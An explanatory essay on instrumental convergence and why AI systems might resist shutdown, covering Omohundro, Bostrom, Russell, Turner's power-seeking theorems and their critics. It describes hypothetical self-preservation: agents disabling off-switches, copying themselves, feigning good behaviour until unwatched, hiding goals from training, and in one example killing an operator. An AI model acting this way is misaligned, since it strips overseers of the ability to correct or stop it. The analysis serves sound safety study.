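# Why an AI might resist being switched off: how the public misunderstands instrumental convergence, and how to explain it

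## What instrumental convergence claims

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals tend to pursue the same intermediate goals. The standard example is staying in operation. A machine that has been switched off cannot play chess, run a warehouse or search for a new drug, so it has a reason to keep running whatever its goal is. Other examples are acquiring money, computing power and information, which help with almost any goal. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, and Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at the University of Oxford, developed the idea. Omohundro (2008), in *The Basic AI Drives*, argued that an AI system with a harmless goal can still behave harmfully unless its designers take care. Bostrom (2012), in *The Superintelligent Will*, gave the claim its name and the formulation that later philosophers usually start from.

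The claim matters to AI safety because it gives a reason to expect shutdown resistance from machines that nobody designed to value their own existence. Shutdown resistance is behaviour in which a system prevents or delays its own switching off. In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) recalled audience members who stood up red in the face and shouted at him, and critics who called the argument anthropomorphic or said it applied only to evolved or emotional systems. His nine-year-old nephew had no trouble explaining it to friends. Anyone can check the argument on paper. In its correct form it makes no mention of feelings, so the objection that machines have no emotions doesn't address it.

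### Agents and their goals

In this literature, an agent is a system that chooses actions according to their expected effect on a goal. The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, describes an artificial agent as having goals in the external world and beliefs about that world, and as doing whatever it believes will best achieve those goals. What the system is made of makes no difference, and Omohundro (2009), in *AGI-08 Talk*, the transcript of a March 2008 lecture, applies the argument equally to neural networks, theorem provers and genetic algorithms. But the definition excludes a good deal of software. Tarsney remarks that a large language model, the kind of program behind a chatbot, is not particularly agentic on its own. It becomes part of an agent when a person supplies an objective, the model draws up a plan, and other software carries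 out the plan and reports the results.

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake, and an instrumental goal because it helps the agent achieve something else. A goal can be both, as survival usually is for humans. People value being alive, and they also need to be alive to finish what they are doing. Bostrom points out that designers could build an artificial agent that places no final value on its own survival, and that it would still have instrumental reasons to survive under a fairly wide range of conditions.

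Self-preservation is behaviour that keeps a system running or keeps its goals unchanged, whatever the cause. A system can show this behaviour without having a survival instinct, which is a built-in motive to stay alive for its own sake, like the one evolution gave animals.

### The thesis and Bostrom's list

Omohundro's running example was a robot whose goal is to play good chess. It can't play when it is off, so it should try to stay on. By the same reasoning, it should acquire resources, because they would help it play better, and resist changes to its goal, because a changed goal would mean less chess. It should also make copies of itself and improve its own algorithms. Omohundro called these tendencies "drives", by which he meant tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them.

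Bostrom disliked the word "drive" because it suggests an inner tug that willpower sometimes resists. He used the example of a tax return. Nobody has a drive to fill one out, yet people with all sorts of plans do it because failing to would bring trouble that gets in the way of those plans. His own thesis is that some things would raise an agent's chance of achieving its goal across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. He paired this with the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal. Taken alone, the orthogonality thesis would seem to make an unfamiliar machine unpredictable. Instrumental convergence makes it somewhat more predictable, since one can guess at an agent's intermediate goals while knowing almost nothing about its final one.

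Bostrom lists five convergent goals. The first is self-preservation, because an agent whose goal lies partly in the future can usually do more to achieve it if it still exists. The second is goal-content integrity, which means keeping one's final goals as they are, for the same reason the chess robot has to resist a change to draughts. Bostrom thinks this is more fundamental than survival, at least for software that can duplicate itself or move between machines. If an exact copy will keep pursuing the goal, losing one running instance may do very little to hinder it. The others are cognitive enhancement (better reasoning and more information), technological perfection (more efficient ways of turning inputs into whatever the agent values) and resource acquisition.

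He gives exceptions to nearly all of them. An agent with a reliable expert adviser may have little use for more intelligence of its own. An agent may change its final goals on purpose, for instance to make a promise credible to a partner who can inspect them. Better technology takes effort and resources to develop and learn. These tendencies depend on conditions, which a small calculation makes clear.

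### One switch, two choices

Suppose an agent assigns a value of 1 to finishing its task and 0 to not finishing. If the agent stays on, it succeeds with probability p = 0.9. Someone may switch it off before it finishes, with probability q = 0.10. The agent can disable the switch, but doing so takes time and attention, which reduces its chance of success by a fraction c = 0.02. Shutdown has no value in itself, positive or negative.

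If the agent leaves the switch alone, it must both stay on and succeed, so the expected value is (1 − q) × p = 0.90 × 0.9 = 0.81. If it disables the switch, it avoids the risk of shutdown but loses a small fraction c of the value, so the expected value is (1 − c) × p = 0.98 × 0.9 = 0.882. An agent that picks the action with the higher expected value disables the switch.

The general condition is (1 − c) × p > (1 − q) × p. Since p multiplies both sides, it cancels, leaving c < q. Disabling the switch helps the agent whenever doing so lowers its chance of success by less than the risk of shutdown does. The condition doesn't depend on the task's difficulty or content. For a task that succeeds one time in ten, the chance of success is 0.098 with the switch disabled and 0.09 with it left alone, so disabling is still better. Doubling the worth of the task doubles both sides. The comparison comes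 out the same way whether the agent is playing chess, cataloguing stamps or looking for a cure for malaria, and this is the convergence in "instrumental convergence".

The advantage equals p × (q − c), which is 0.072 for the original task and 0.008 for the long shot. So agents with very different tasks share an incentive, but for some of them it is so weak that almost any other consideration would outweigh it.

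The length of the task also matters, because q counts only a shutdown that comes before the task is done. Stuart Russell remarked that a robot cannot fetch the coffee if it is dead. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) points out that survival is useful to that robot only until it has fetched the coffee, whereas goals of broad scope give rise to instrumental goals over much longer periods. The example treats shutdown as a single event, but *Human Control* (2023) notes that a one-step problem can serve as a snapshot of a longer process in which the system could shut down at every moment. The chance of shutdown therefore grows with the length of the task. If the daily chance is 1%, a one-day errand has q = 0.01, and disabling the switch is not worth a loss of 0.02. For a thirty-day project, q is about 0.26, and disabling the switch is worth the same loss.

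### When the goal gives shutdown a value

So far the agent's goal has given shutdown a value of zero. Suppose it gives shutdown a value of u instead. Leaving the switch alone then yields 0.81 + 0.10 × u, because in one case out of ten the agent gets u instead of a chance at the task. Disabling the switch still yields 0.882. The agent can also press the switch itself, which yields u if pressing it carries no penalty and is certain to work.

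| Value of shutdown (u) | Leave the switch alone | Disable it | Press it | The agent's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.81 | 0.882 | 0 | disable |
| 0.5 | 0.86 | 0.882 | 0.5 | disable |
| 0.8 | 0.89 | 0.882 | 0.8 | leave alone |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.882 | 0.90 | leave alone (level with pressing) |
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.882 | 1 | press |

Resisting shutdown no longer benefits the agent once u, the value of shutdown under its goal, passes 0.72. At u = 0.9, leaving the switch alone yields 0.90, which is more than disabling it yields. Above 0.9, the agent does better by causing its own shutdown. Only u changes between rows, while the agent's planning ability, the switch and the odds stay the same.

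The quiet range depends on p, so a designer can't settle the matter by choosing a u between 0.72 and 0.90. For a task that succeeds half the time, the range runs from 0.40 to 0.50, and a machine with u fixed at 0.9 would switch itself off rather than attempt it. The range also exists only because tampering has a cost, c. If c were zero, the range would shrink to the single point where u equals p.

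The philosopher Elliott Thornley has turned this into theorems. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (2026) describes his model, in which an agent can Leave a shutdown button alone, Prevent it from being pressed, or Press it, and each choice gives a different probability of shutdown. Suppose the agent cares only about results, and not about the act of tampering itself. It will reliably choose Prevent if it prefers its prospects with the button unpressed, and Press if it prefers its prospects with the button pressed. It will leave the button alone only if it is exactly indifferent between the two. *The Law of Stop* (2026), a legal study of the power to halt AI agents, also reports Thornley's findings that agents under seemingly modest conditions often manipulate the button even when they lose something by doing so, and that properties that make an agent useful, such as patience, can strengthen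 the incentive.

*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) calls a system corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it, despite a rational agent's default incentive to resist. *New paper* (2014), the announcement by their institute, MIRI, describes the task as finding goals that make an agent shut down safely on request without giving it a reason to prevent the request or provoke it.

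The dependence on u can produce odd results. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2016) examines a mathematically ideal, reward-maximising agent for which death has a fixed value of zero. The agent avoids certain death if rewards are never negative and seeks death if they are always negative. Subtracting a large enough constant from every reward therefore makes a self-preserving agent suicidal, although its ranking of everything that can happen to it while it runs stays the same. *Shutdown-seeking AI* (2024) proposes using this deliberately. An agent whose final goal is its own shutdown, and which has access to its own off-button, would push the button without needing to gather resources first.

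### Resources and power

The reasoning about the switch applies to anything else that raises the agent's chance of success. Without the switch, the same agent succeeds with probability 0.90. A second computer would raise that to 0.95, but the agent would lose 2% of its chance of success in acquiring it. The result is 0.98 × 0.95 = 0.931, which is higher than 0.90, so it gets the computer. A third computer that raised the rate from 0.95 to 0.96 with the same 2% loss would not be worth getting, since 0.98 × 0.96 is about 0.941, which is lower than 0.95. In *Rational agents have universal drives*, Omohundro (2013) says the chess robot would seek more computing power, and money for chess books and tutors. If its goal counts nothing but chess, breaking into computers and robbing banks are just ways to get these resources.

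Power-seeking, in this context, means gaining resources, access or influence that widen what an agent can do. The second computer already counts, so power-seeking need not mean political domination. Tarsney suggests that many if not all of the proposed convergent goals are forms of power-seeking, including survival, because an agent that is off has no power to pursue anything. How far an agent goes in acquiring resources depends on how much effort they take to get. Bostrom expected that an agent with mature technology and no rivals would need so little effort to get extra resources that it might go on acquiring them indefinitely, while an agent without such technology, or with competitors of similar strength, may often find them not worth the effort.

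### What has to be true for the argument to apply

Instrumental convergence assumes a system that plans towards a goal by comparing courses of action by their expected results and taking the better one. Tarsney, whose own analysis uses agents that maximise expected value, grants that this is a substantive assumption. It concerns how an agent reasons about means and does not limit its final goal.

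The agent also has to know about the switch, because the calculation uses its own estimate of q. An agent that puts the risk at 1% expects a 0.891 chance of success if it leaves the switch alone and 0.882 if it disables it, so it leaves it alone, however often its operators actually intend to press it. The agent must also be able to tamper with the switch without losing too much of its chance of success. If it can't reach the switch at all, it has no choice to make. Good physical and software protection works by raising c. If tampering would use up 15% of the agent's chance of success, disabling the switch yields 0.765, compared with 0.81 for leaving it alone, so the agent has no incentive to disable it.

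Finally, the agent must have no stronger goal that favors leaving the switch alone. Suppose its goals also count tampering with the switch as a loss of 0.1. Disabling now yields 0.782, less than 0.81, so the agent leaves the switch alone. But a fixed penalty deters tampering only when the stakes are small. If the task is worth 2, disabling yields 1.664 and leaving the switch alone yields 1.62, so the agent disables the switch despite the penalty. *The Law of Stop* cites Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, who conclude that, to rule out evasion, the gap in value would have to be infinitely larger than anything the task is worth, which in effect means prohibiting tampering altogether.

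### What the argument leaves open

The example uses only probabilities and the positive or negative values of outcomes, so a program with no consciousness or fear of death could run the comparison. Resisting doesn't require hatred either. In Omohundro's bleakest version of the story, a roboticist keeps trying to unplug the chess robot, and the robot ends up killing him, without ill will, because he is preventing it from playing more games. Omohundro's explanation is that a goal made up only of chess puts no negative weight on murder.

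Bostrom claims only that many agents are likely to pursue these goals. He warns that knowing an agent has reason to pursue them does not make its behaviour easy to predict, since a very capable agent may find ways to do so that nobody else has thought of. The argument also does not apply to software that does no planning, or to an agent that will finish its task before anyone tries to switch it off. Omohundro excluded "perverse" goals such as turning oneself off, though he thought them irrelevant to most real systems.

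Bostrom's definition uses the word "implying" to move from the claim that something would help with many goals to the claim that many agents will actually pursue it. The philosopher David Thorstad separates these claims in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026). Money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Whether an agent pursues something useful therefore depends on what else it values, as in the example above with the penalty of 0.1. Thorstad also distinguishes a much stronger claim, that a wide range of agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. That claim needs a separate argument, since a calculation about one off switch does not establish it.

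## The explanation from goals and the objections to it

In a well-known version of the argument, which appears in his book *Human Compatible* (2019), the computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a robot whose only instruction is to fetch a cup of coffee. His lecture slides give the robot's reasoning as a syllogism: it must fetch the coffee, it can't do that if it is dead, and so it must disable its off-switch. The word "dead" is a joke, and the reasoning doesn't depend on the robot minding its death. An article in Scientific American that uses the same robot explains that its self-preservation follows from having a purpose, and is neither innate nor something anyone put there.

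Russell (2017) lists reasons people give for ignoring the problem, one of which is that engineers should simply not put in "human" goals like self-preservation. He replies that death isn't bad in itself, but it makes coffee hard to fetch. Leaving out a survival goal therefore doesn't remove the robot's reason to avoid being switched off, because that reason comes from the goal of fetching coffee.

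This explanation of shutdown resistance has several strengths. It assumes only that the machine has a goal that shutdown would leave unfinished, knows about the switch, and can tamper with it without too much effort or risk. It would apply even to a machine that had no evolutionary history and had never processed human writing. It also makes testable predictions. If a robot resists shutdown because shutdown would stop it from bringing coffee, its resistance should weaken when a second robot is ready to bring the coffee, and stop once the coffee is delivered. If the robot guarded its switch just as hard after the delivery, its resistance would need another explanation.

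Yudkowsky and Soares make the case to general readers in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), but they start from a harsher premise. In Russell's story, somebody chose the goal and left out everything else that matters. In their account, training leaves a system with goals its makers never intended, and the system can know exactly what they wanted without pursuing it. The rest of the reasoning is the same as for the coffee robot. According to *Book Review*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, the book follows the basic case with a story of how disaster might happen, in which an AI releases a seemingly mild virus that later causes cancers, knowing that people will turn to it for cures. The Argument's magazine review, *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, notes that the two writers take care to present this as one possibility among many. Finding the virus far-fetched therefore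 does not by itself reveal a fault in the basic argument.

### "Just unplug it"

Russell replied in his 2017 slides that a superintelligent machine would have thought of that too. The coffee robot compares actions by their expected results, which include someone pulling the plug, so it has a reason to act before anyone does. The crudest way to prevent this is to block the socket, but the robot could also copy itself to other computers. Or it could behave well while the plug still works, since misbehaving early invites a shutdown, and pursue its goal openly only later. Good behaviour under threat of shutdown is therefore weak evidence about what the machine will do once the threat is gone.

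An AI can be hard to switch off even if it isn't scheming. *Un-unpluggability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, points out that if a system gains power fast enough, people can't react in time, even with access to the switch. People may also come to depend on a system so heavily that they are unwilling to lose it. And "we can just unplug it" doesn't specify who "we" are or how we would agree to do it. A hospital that runs on a piece of software may disagree strongly with the company that sells it about when to turn it off.

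Still, the objection is right about most of the systems people use today. They run on computers that a company controls, and its staff can stop the program, withdraw its passwords or cut the power without the program's cooperation. Such a system either can't tamper with these controls or would lose most of its chance of success by doing so. Unplugging works because the plug is in reach, the operators notice in time and they are willing to bear the loss. Engineers and managers can try to maintain these conditions, and *Un-unpluggability* recommends avoiding systems that don't meet them.

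### "Program it to accept shutdown"

One objection is that if the machine follows its goals, designers could give it a goal that includes respect for the off-switch. One difficulty is deciding how much the machine should value being shut down. If it values shutdown too little, it still has an incentive to tamper with the switch, and if it values shutdown too much, it will press the switch itself. The right amount also changes with the task.

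To avoid this, Russell (2019) proposes leaving the machine uncertain about what people want. In his model, a robot is considering an action whose value to the human, U, it doesn't know. It can act at once, switch itself off (which is worth 0), or wait for the human to either approve the action or switch the robot off. Russell states as a theorem that the robot has a positive incentive to let the human switch it off.

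For example, suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If the robot waits, and the human permits good actions and stops bad ones, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6. The off-switch is therefore worth 4 to the robot, because it lets the human stop the robot's mistakes.

The result depends on the human's judgment, though. Suppose the human errs with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. Waiting is then worth 6 − 10e, which is better than acting at once only if e is below 0.4, the robot's own chance of being wrong if it acts. With symmetrical payoffs like these, deferring is better whenever the human errs less often than the robot would by acting. A robot that is 99% sure the action is good will wait only for a human who errs less than 1% of the time. The incentive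 to defer therefore shrinks as the robot learns more, or if it overestimates what it knows. The result also depends on the robot having the goal of satisfying human preferences, whatever they turn out to be, and somebody has to build that goal into the machine.

The word "program" is also misleading, because engineers don't write the goals of a modern AI system line by line. They reward behaviour during training, and they get whatever produces that behaviour. Thorstad describes cases in which this went wrong. Researchers rewarded an agent for keeping down the number of visibly unwatered tomatoes, and it learned to put a bucket over its head so that it saw none. Another agent, trained to open chests with keys, also acquired the goal of collecting keys. When keys were plentiful, it collected them and ignored the chests.

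Training a machine to accept shutdown is open to both kinds of error. Rewarding it for not resisting in tests might produce a machine that doesn't resist, or one that doesn't resist when it thinks it is being tested. Both would earn the same reward in those tests, so the difference might appear only in real use. Thorstad grants that such a difference may be hard to find, because researchers still struggle to interpret the insides of these systems and because a system with an unwanted goal may have a reason to hide it. The training is still possible, but "we told it to allow shutdown" describes only what the training was meant to do, so somebody still has to check the result.

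### "A smart machine would know better than to pursue a silly goal"

"Know better" can mean that the machine understands what people wanted, or that it wants the same thing. The objection works only in the second sense, but people who raise it usually argue only for the first. The coffee robot might predict in detail how horrified its owner would be to find the off-switch disabled. If its goal is only coffee, it can use that prediction to estimate how soon the owner will try to unplug it. The owner's horror counts against disabling the switch only if the robot's goal gives it weight.

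Yudkowsky uses evolution to illustrate that knowing what a process selected you for doesn't make it your purpose. Natural selection shaped people to leave surviving children. Plenty of people understand this, but very few organise their lives around having as many children as possible. Greater intelligence doesn't by itself make a goal look silly either. Gallow's *Instrumental Divergence* illustrates Bostrom's orthogonality thesis with a brilliant AI whose only wish is to make paperclips or dance the Macarena, which seems silly to us because we have other goals.

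This reply establishes that a clever machine *could* have a goal its makers would hate, but the critics have stronger arguments about how likely that is. Thorstad discusses Russell's story in which people ask a superintelligent system to cure cancer as fast as possible, and it gives every living person tumours to run its trials. Thorstad put the idea to GPT-4o, an OpenAI language model, and got a reply rejecting it and stating that the model's aim would be to save lives and end suffering. He argues that systems that take instructions in ordinary language are much less prone to this kind of literal interpretation than systems that need their goal as a formula.

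Explanations should drop the caricature of a genius machine that misunderstands a simple request. We learn less about goals from the exchange. A model's answer to a hypothetical question shows that it can produce the right reasons, but a system that could recite those reasons without acting on them would give the same answer. How systems act when those reasons conflict with a task would be better evidence. Gallow notes, in the optimists' favor, that a machine trained for a particular task seems more likely to want that than something arbitrary, though he sets this point aside for the sake of argument.

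### Mitchell's errand

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, disputes the coffee story. In Quanta Magazine's *Why Do We Tell Ourselves Scary Stories About AI?*, she responds to Geoffrey Hinton's version of the subgoal argument by saying "that's not how humans operate." A person you send for coffee doesn't start accumulating all the resources in the world or doing everything possible to avoid being stopped. She thinks the argument rests on a mistaken assumption about how intelligence works.

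She is right about the person, but people behave this way because they have other goals. Someone sent for coffee also wants to keep their friends and their job, stay out of prison and be home for dinner. They also get tired, and they don't expect anyone to stop them. Thorstad's refusal to rob a bank has the same explanation. Gallow gives a milder example. A billion dollars would help him achieve his ends, but he isn't likely to pursue it, because he doesn't value the wealth more than the time it would take, and he might fail. Competing goals and costs explain all this restraint, and the argument from goals allows for both. When the stakes are higher, people do take precautions, such as planning for traffic when they are delivering a donated kidney.

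So the human case doesn't refute the argument, but it does show how much the argument depends on the robot having a single goal. A machine that only wants to fetch coffee has none of the things that hold a person back, except the effort and risk involved.

However, the time and effort involved are enough to rule out many instrumental steps. Gallow imagines an agent whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources or developing advanced technology would be irrational for it, because either would delay the milk. A robot that conquers the world on its way to fetch coffee is therefore a caricature, even by the theory's own standards. Hoarding on that scale makes sense only for a goal with no natural end. Disabling an off switch is much quicker, and it makes sense even on an errand if it takes a second and the risk of interruption is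 real.

Mitchell herself cites an example of a single-minded agent. The science fiction writer Ted Chiang asked what kind of entity pursues one goal at all costs, and answered that a big corporation does. She uses his answer to explain where the fantasy comes from. But if he is right, narrow goals and ruthless means can also go together in an agent made up of ordinary people. It is still disputed whether AI systems will resemble the corporation or the person sent for coffee, and pointing out how people behave can't settle that.

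She also gives the example of Sora, OpenAI's video generator. Nobody worries that Sora will guard against being shut off before it finishes a clip, and she thinks we worry about chatbots only because they use language so well. Her warning about fluency is fair. But Sora, as she describes it, doesn't weigh courses of action, so the argument doesn't apply to it, or to a chatbot that merely answers questions.

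### What Turner and colleagues proved

The exchanges so far rely on single examples, and an opponent can always offer another. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid this problem in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, which appeared in conference proceedings in 2021, by counting over all possible goals. They wanted to know whether the worry about power-seeking was only anthropomorphism.

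The setting is a Markov decision process, a mathematical model in which an agent moves among a finite number of states by choosing actions. A reward function assigns a number to each state. A policy is a rule for which action to take in each state, and it is optimal if no other policy yields more reward. Shutdown is a terminal state, which the agent can't leave once it enters.

Suppose, for example, that an agent can either shut down or enter a building with three rooms and stay in any one of them forever. Each of these four outcomes has a different reward, from 1 to 4. An agent that maximises its long-run average reward will choose the outcome worth 4. There are 24 ways to assign the rewards, and shutdown is worth 4 in 6 of them. In the other 18, the best policy avoids shutdown. With 999 rooms and rewards from 1 to 1,000, shutdown would be best in one assignment out of a thousand.

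In the paper, "most" means at least half of the versions of any given reward function that can be made by shuffling which states get which rewards. The theorems state conditions under which at least that many versions favour the action that keeps more options open. The key condition is a kind of symmetry in which the larger set of options contains a copy of the smaller one. The building, for example, contains a copy of the shutdown state because it has a place where the agent can remain.

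The same count applies to any single room, which gets the 4 in only 6 of the 24 cases. Turner and colleagues address this. Their result implies that a robot which maximises average reward will tend not to stay in one particular spot forever, but it may well pass through that spot on the way elsewhere. It can't pass through shutdown, so the tendency to end up elsewhere becomes a tendency to avoid shutdown altogether. Their Pac-Man example keeps the maze and the ghosts but discards the usual score. For most reward functions, it is still best not to die immediately, because the player can reach many more outcomes by staying alive.

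The paper also defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Roughly, an agent's power in a state is the average reward it could get from then on, across many possible reward functions. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, an agent that has shut down has a power of 1/2, the average reward of the one state it can be in. An agent that can choose between two states to stay in has a power of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such rewards.

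Seeking power in this sense is not always optimal. In one environment from the paper, one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3, yet when rewards are drawn at random, the first action is optimal only a third of the time. In *Clarifying Power-Seeking and Instrumental Convergence*, a follow-up to an earlier post, Turner wrote that one relationship he had shown between power-seeking and optimal action was "a bit tautological" and that he would soften his language.

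These results apply to optimal policies in finite models whose state the agent can fully observe. Turner and colleagues point out that many real tasks are only partly observable and that learned policies are rarely optimal. They expect their main conclusions to generalise but leave showing this to future work. The claim most people remember, that such agents would accumulate resources at everyone else's expense, is a conjecture in the paper. They say they don't yet formally understand when power-seeking policies disempower other agents, and they caution in their conclusion that the results don't prove that superintelligent AI will seek power.

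### Where Thorstad and Gallow disagree

Thorstad accepts the theorems but disputes what follows from them. He points out that a result about avoiding shutdown doesn't establish that agents would disempower humanity. An agent that keeps its options open might use them to benefit people, drink green tea or save the whales.

He also challenges the counting itself. He replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states that an agent can wander through forever but never leave, and where it can only do something harmless such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is big enough, it contains a copy of everything outside it, and the same theorem then implies that most reward functions send the agent into Dreamland. Either the theorem means what people take it to mean, and we can neutralise dangerous agents by offering them a large enough Dreamland, or a sensible agent would treat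 all those states as much the same, like one shutdown state. In the latter case, we can infer little from the number of states about what the agent will do, in Dreamland or outside it.

The deeper objection is that counting the ways to shuffle an agent's values among its options doesn't show which values the agent is likely to have. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping those numbers would give the values of a man who robs old ladies, but it doesn't follow that Thorstad could easily have been that man. Adding blackmail and murder to the options increases the number of shuffles that produce a criminal, but it doesn't make Thorstad any more likely to have been one. People get their goals from upbringing and AIs get theirs from training, and neither process shuffles values among options.

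Turner and colleagues concede part of this. Their count is a starting point for someone with no prior information, and they note that we do have some, because designers usually try to specify a good reward function. The two sides disagree about how far training narrows the range of goals. Thorstad thinks it narrows the range a great deal as systems become more capable. He says that no known case of a goal gone wrong is close to as extreme as a catastrophe would require, and that many of the known cases involve very simple systems. This is a reasonable objection to the catastrophe claim, but a much weaker one to the claim about ordinary shutdown resistance, which requires only a goal that gives too little weight to leaving the switch alone.

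J. Dmitri Gallow, also a philosopher, disputes the convergence itself. He assumes, with Bostrom, that we can infer nothing about an agent's desires from its intelligence, so he draws the desires of an imaginary superintelligent agent called Sia at random. He proves that in a one-off decision between any two options, random desires are equally likely to favour either. Sia is therefore as likely to prefer a world in which she doesn't survive as one in which she does. He concludes that we should give no better than even odds to her making choices that promote her survival, improve her thinking or gain her resources.

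He does find three biases. Sia leans towards options that leave less to chance, towards keeping her present desires, and towards options that give her more choices later. These biases can be slight. In one of his illustrations with three options, Sia's chances of choosing them are about 38%, 33% and 29%, where pure chance would give a third each. His analysis supports only one of Bostrom's five convergent goals, the preservation of desires. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Southan, Ward and Semler, 2025) disputes even that one, arguing that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

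Gallow gets even odds on survival, while Turner and colleagues find that most reward functions favour it. The results differ partly because the papers allow goals to be about different things. Turner and colleagues attach rewards to states, so it makes no difference how the agent got there. Gallow lets Sia care about everything, including the choices she makes on the way. If she loves calculating the digits of π, she might prefer not to interrupt her calculations to seize the world's computers. Timing also matters, because Turner and colleagues' agent picks the best of many states after it has stayed on, which makes staying on attractive. Gallow finds the same effect when he turns to decisions in several stages, where Sia is biased towards having more choices later. He insists that this isn't a bias towards survival or power as such, though the two biases may coincide in a particular decision.

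I think this objection weakens the coffee robot example less than it weakens the grand conclusions. Gallow's even odds are for an agent whose desires we know nothing about. We do know the robot's goal, which is to bring about something that hasn't happened yet, and the robot has to be running to do that. People mostly build machines for goals of this kind. When a machine has such a goal, its incentive to stay on doesn't depend on what most possible goals would favour.

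### Popular statements that go too far

"Any AI will seek power" misstates the theorems in almost every word. They cover most reward functions, where "most" means most ways of shuffling a reward function. They are about optimal policies in small mathematical worlds, and no AI product is an optimal policy in such a world. "Power" in the theorems means the ability to achieve many different things, which is much less than ruling over people. *You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead*, a retelling of Russell's argument for lay readers, makes a similar mistake when it extends the scenario to any intelligent system with a specific objective. Gallow's milk deliverer has a specific objective, but it has no use for most of the things that are supposed to help with almost any goal.

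No one has proved that AI will resist being switched off, either. Turner and colleagues write that agents which maximise average reward would generally stop us from deactivating them "if physically possible". That condition is easy to leave out when retelling the result, and the reply "just unplug it" currently depends on AI being physically unable to stop us. The *Scientific American* article describes the coffee robot disabling its switch or "even exterminating anyone who might interfere". The robot would have such a strong incentive only if fetching coffee were its sole directive, so that nothing in its goals counted against killing people.

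The claim that catastrophe is the *default* outcome goes furthest beyond what the theorems prove. Gallow notes that Bostrom hedged this claim, whereas Yudkowsky has said outright that the most likely result of building superhuman AI under anything like present circumstances is the death of everyone on Earth. Whatever its merits, that forecast depends on premises about training and the strength of an AI's desires that theorems about options don't establish. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne regard the force of convergence arguments as still under investigation, and they compare AI systems to nation-states. States seek power, but most of them don't obliterate every competitor, perhaps because they also care a little about people in other countries.

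## The explanation from a survival instinct

Much of the public debate starts from animals rather than from the coffee robot's reasoning. Animals protect themselves because evolution gave them a motive to stay alive, so people ask whether machines have that motive too. Alarmed writers say machines have it or soon will, while reassuring writers say machines lack it because they never evolved. Both groups assume that a machine would resist shutdown only if it had a survival instinct, but according to the argument from goals, it could resist without one.

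### One premise, two conclusions

The historian Yuval Noah Harari is among the best-known speakers warning about AI. Quanta Magazine reports that he told political and industry leaders at Davos in January 2026 that four billion years of evolution had shown that anything that wants to survive learns to lie and manipulate. He added that the last four years had shown that "AI agents can acquire the will to survive". In an interview with The Economist, reported by the Romanian news site Digi24, he called survival the first thing that practically any entity learns as it develops. Elsewhere he called it the most fundamental goal of any agent.

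That last remark could be read as Bostrom's thesis, if "fundamental" means that an agent has to survive to do most other things. But in the interview Harari appealed to evolution, which favours survival only so far as it helps an organism reproduce, so survival isn't always the basic goal even among animals. A Human Progress essay about HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, mentions the honeybee, which dies when it stings, and the male praying mantis, which the female may eat after mating. AI systems also haven't gone through four billion years of selection for staying switched on.

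Other speakers mix the two explanations. In a 2025 lecture, Geoffrey Hinton said of chatbots that "they want to survive like we do", which sounds like a claim about instinct. When Quanta's writer asked him whether the model Claude had a survival instinct, he gave the argument from goals instead. TRT World's *Advanced AI models show “survival-like” behaviours, researchers warn* reports a possible "survival drive", and further down Steven Adler, a former OpenAI employee, explains that surviving is a useful step towards many goals. Russell himself spoke in 2026 of a "self-preservation instinct", according to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, though he attributed it to AI imitating people.

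On the reassuring side, the neuroscientist Tony Zador and Yann LeCun, then a leading AI researcher at Facebook, published "Don't Fear the Terminator" in Scientific American in 2019. Their central claim was that people overestimate the threat of an accidental AI takeover because they confuse intelligence with a drive to dominate, and that intelligence no more produces such a drive "than horns do". *Debate on Instrumental Convergence between LeCun, Russell, Bengio, Zador, and More*, a record of the public argument that followed, includes this claim.

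The coffee robot isn't ambitious, and without an errand it would have no reason to resist being switched off. The comparison therefore counts against the idea that being clever makes a machine ambitious.

The psychologist Steven Pinker, whom the Human Progress essayist quotes, makes a similar point with a joke. He writes that no law turns intelligent agents into "ruthless conquistadors", and that we already know of an advanced form of intelligence without this defect, namely women. The essayist adds in a footnote that women still have an instinct for self-preservation and won't let anyone tamper with their life goals. Pinker's example is therefore evidence against a link between intelligence and conquest, but not against shutdown resistance, since a machine can resist being switched off without wanting to rule anyone.

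### The 2019 exchange

LeCun shared the article on Facebook, and an argument began in the comments. Elliot Olds wrote that the people most worried about AI base their worry on instrumental goals. He gave the example of an AI told to make as much money as possible on the stock market, and said he had never seen LeCun address this point.

Russell then expressed the argument as a toy Markov decision process. The agent's only reward comes from fetching the coffee, a human has some small probability of switching it off, and the agent has a button that switches off the human. The optimal solution includes pressing the button. Russell stressed that he had put in no hatred, desire for power or survival instinct. Pressing the button does not reduce the agent's reward, so c is zero in the notation used earlier, and any risk of shutdown above zero is enough to make pressing it optimal.

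Yoshua Bengio, another leading AI researcher, asked LeCun to respond. LeCun first replied that the robot's "self-preservation instinct disappears" once it has brought the coffee, so its owner can turn it off then. This is what the argument from goals predicts, whereas an instinct would remain after the delivery.

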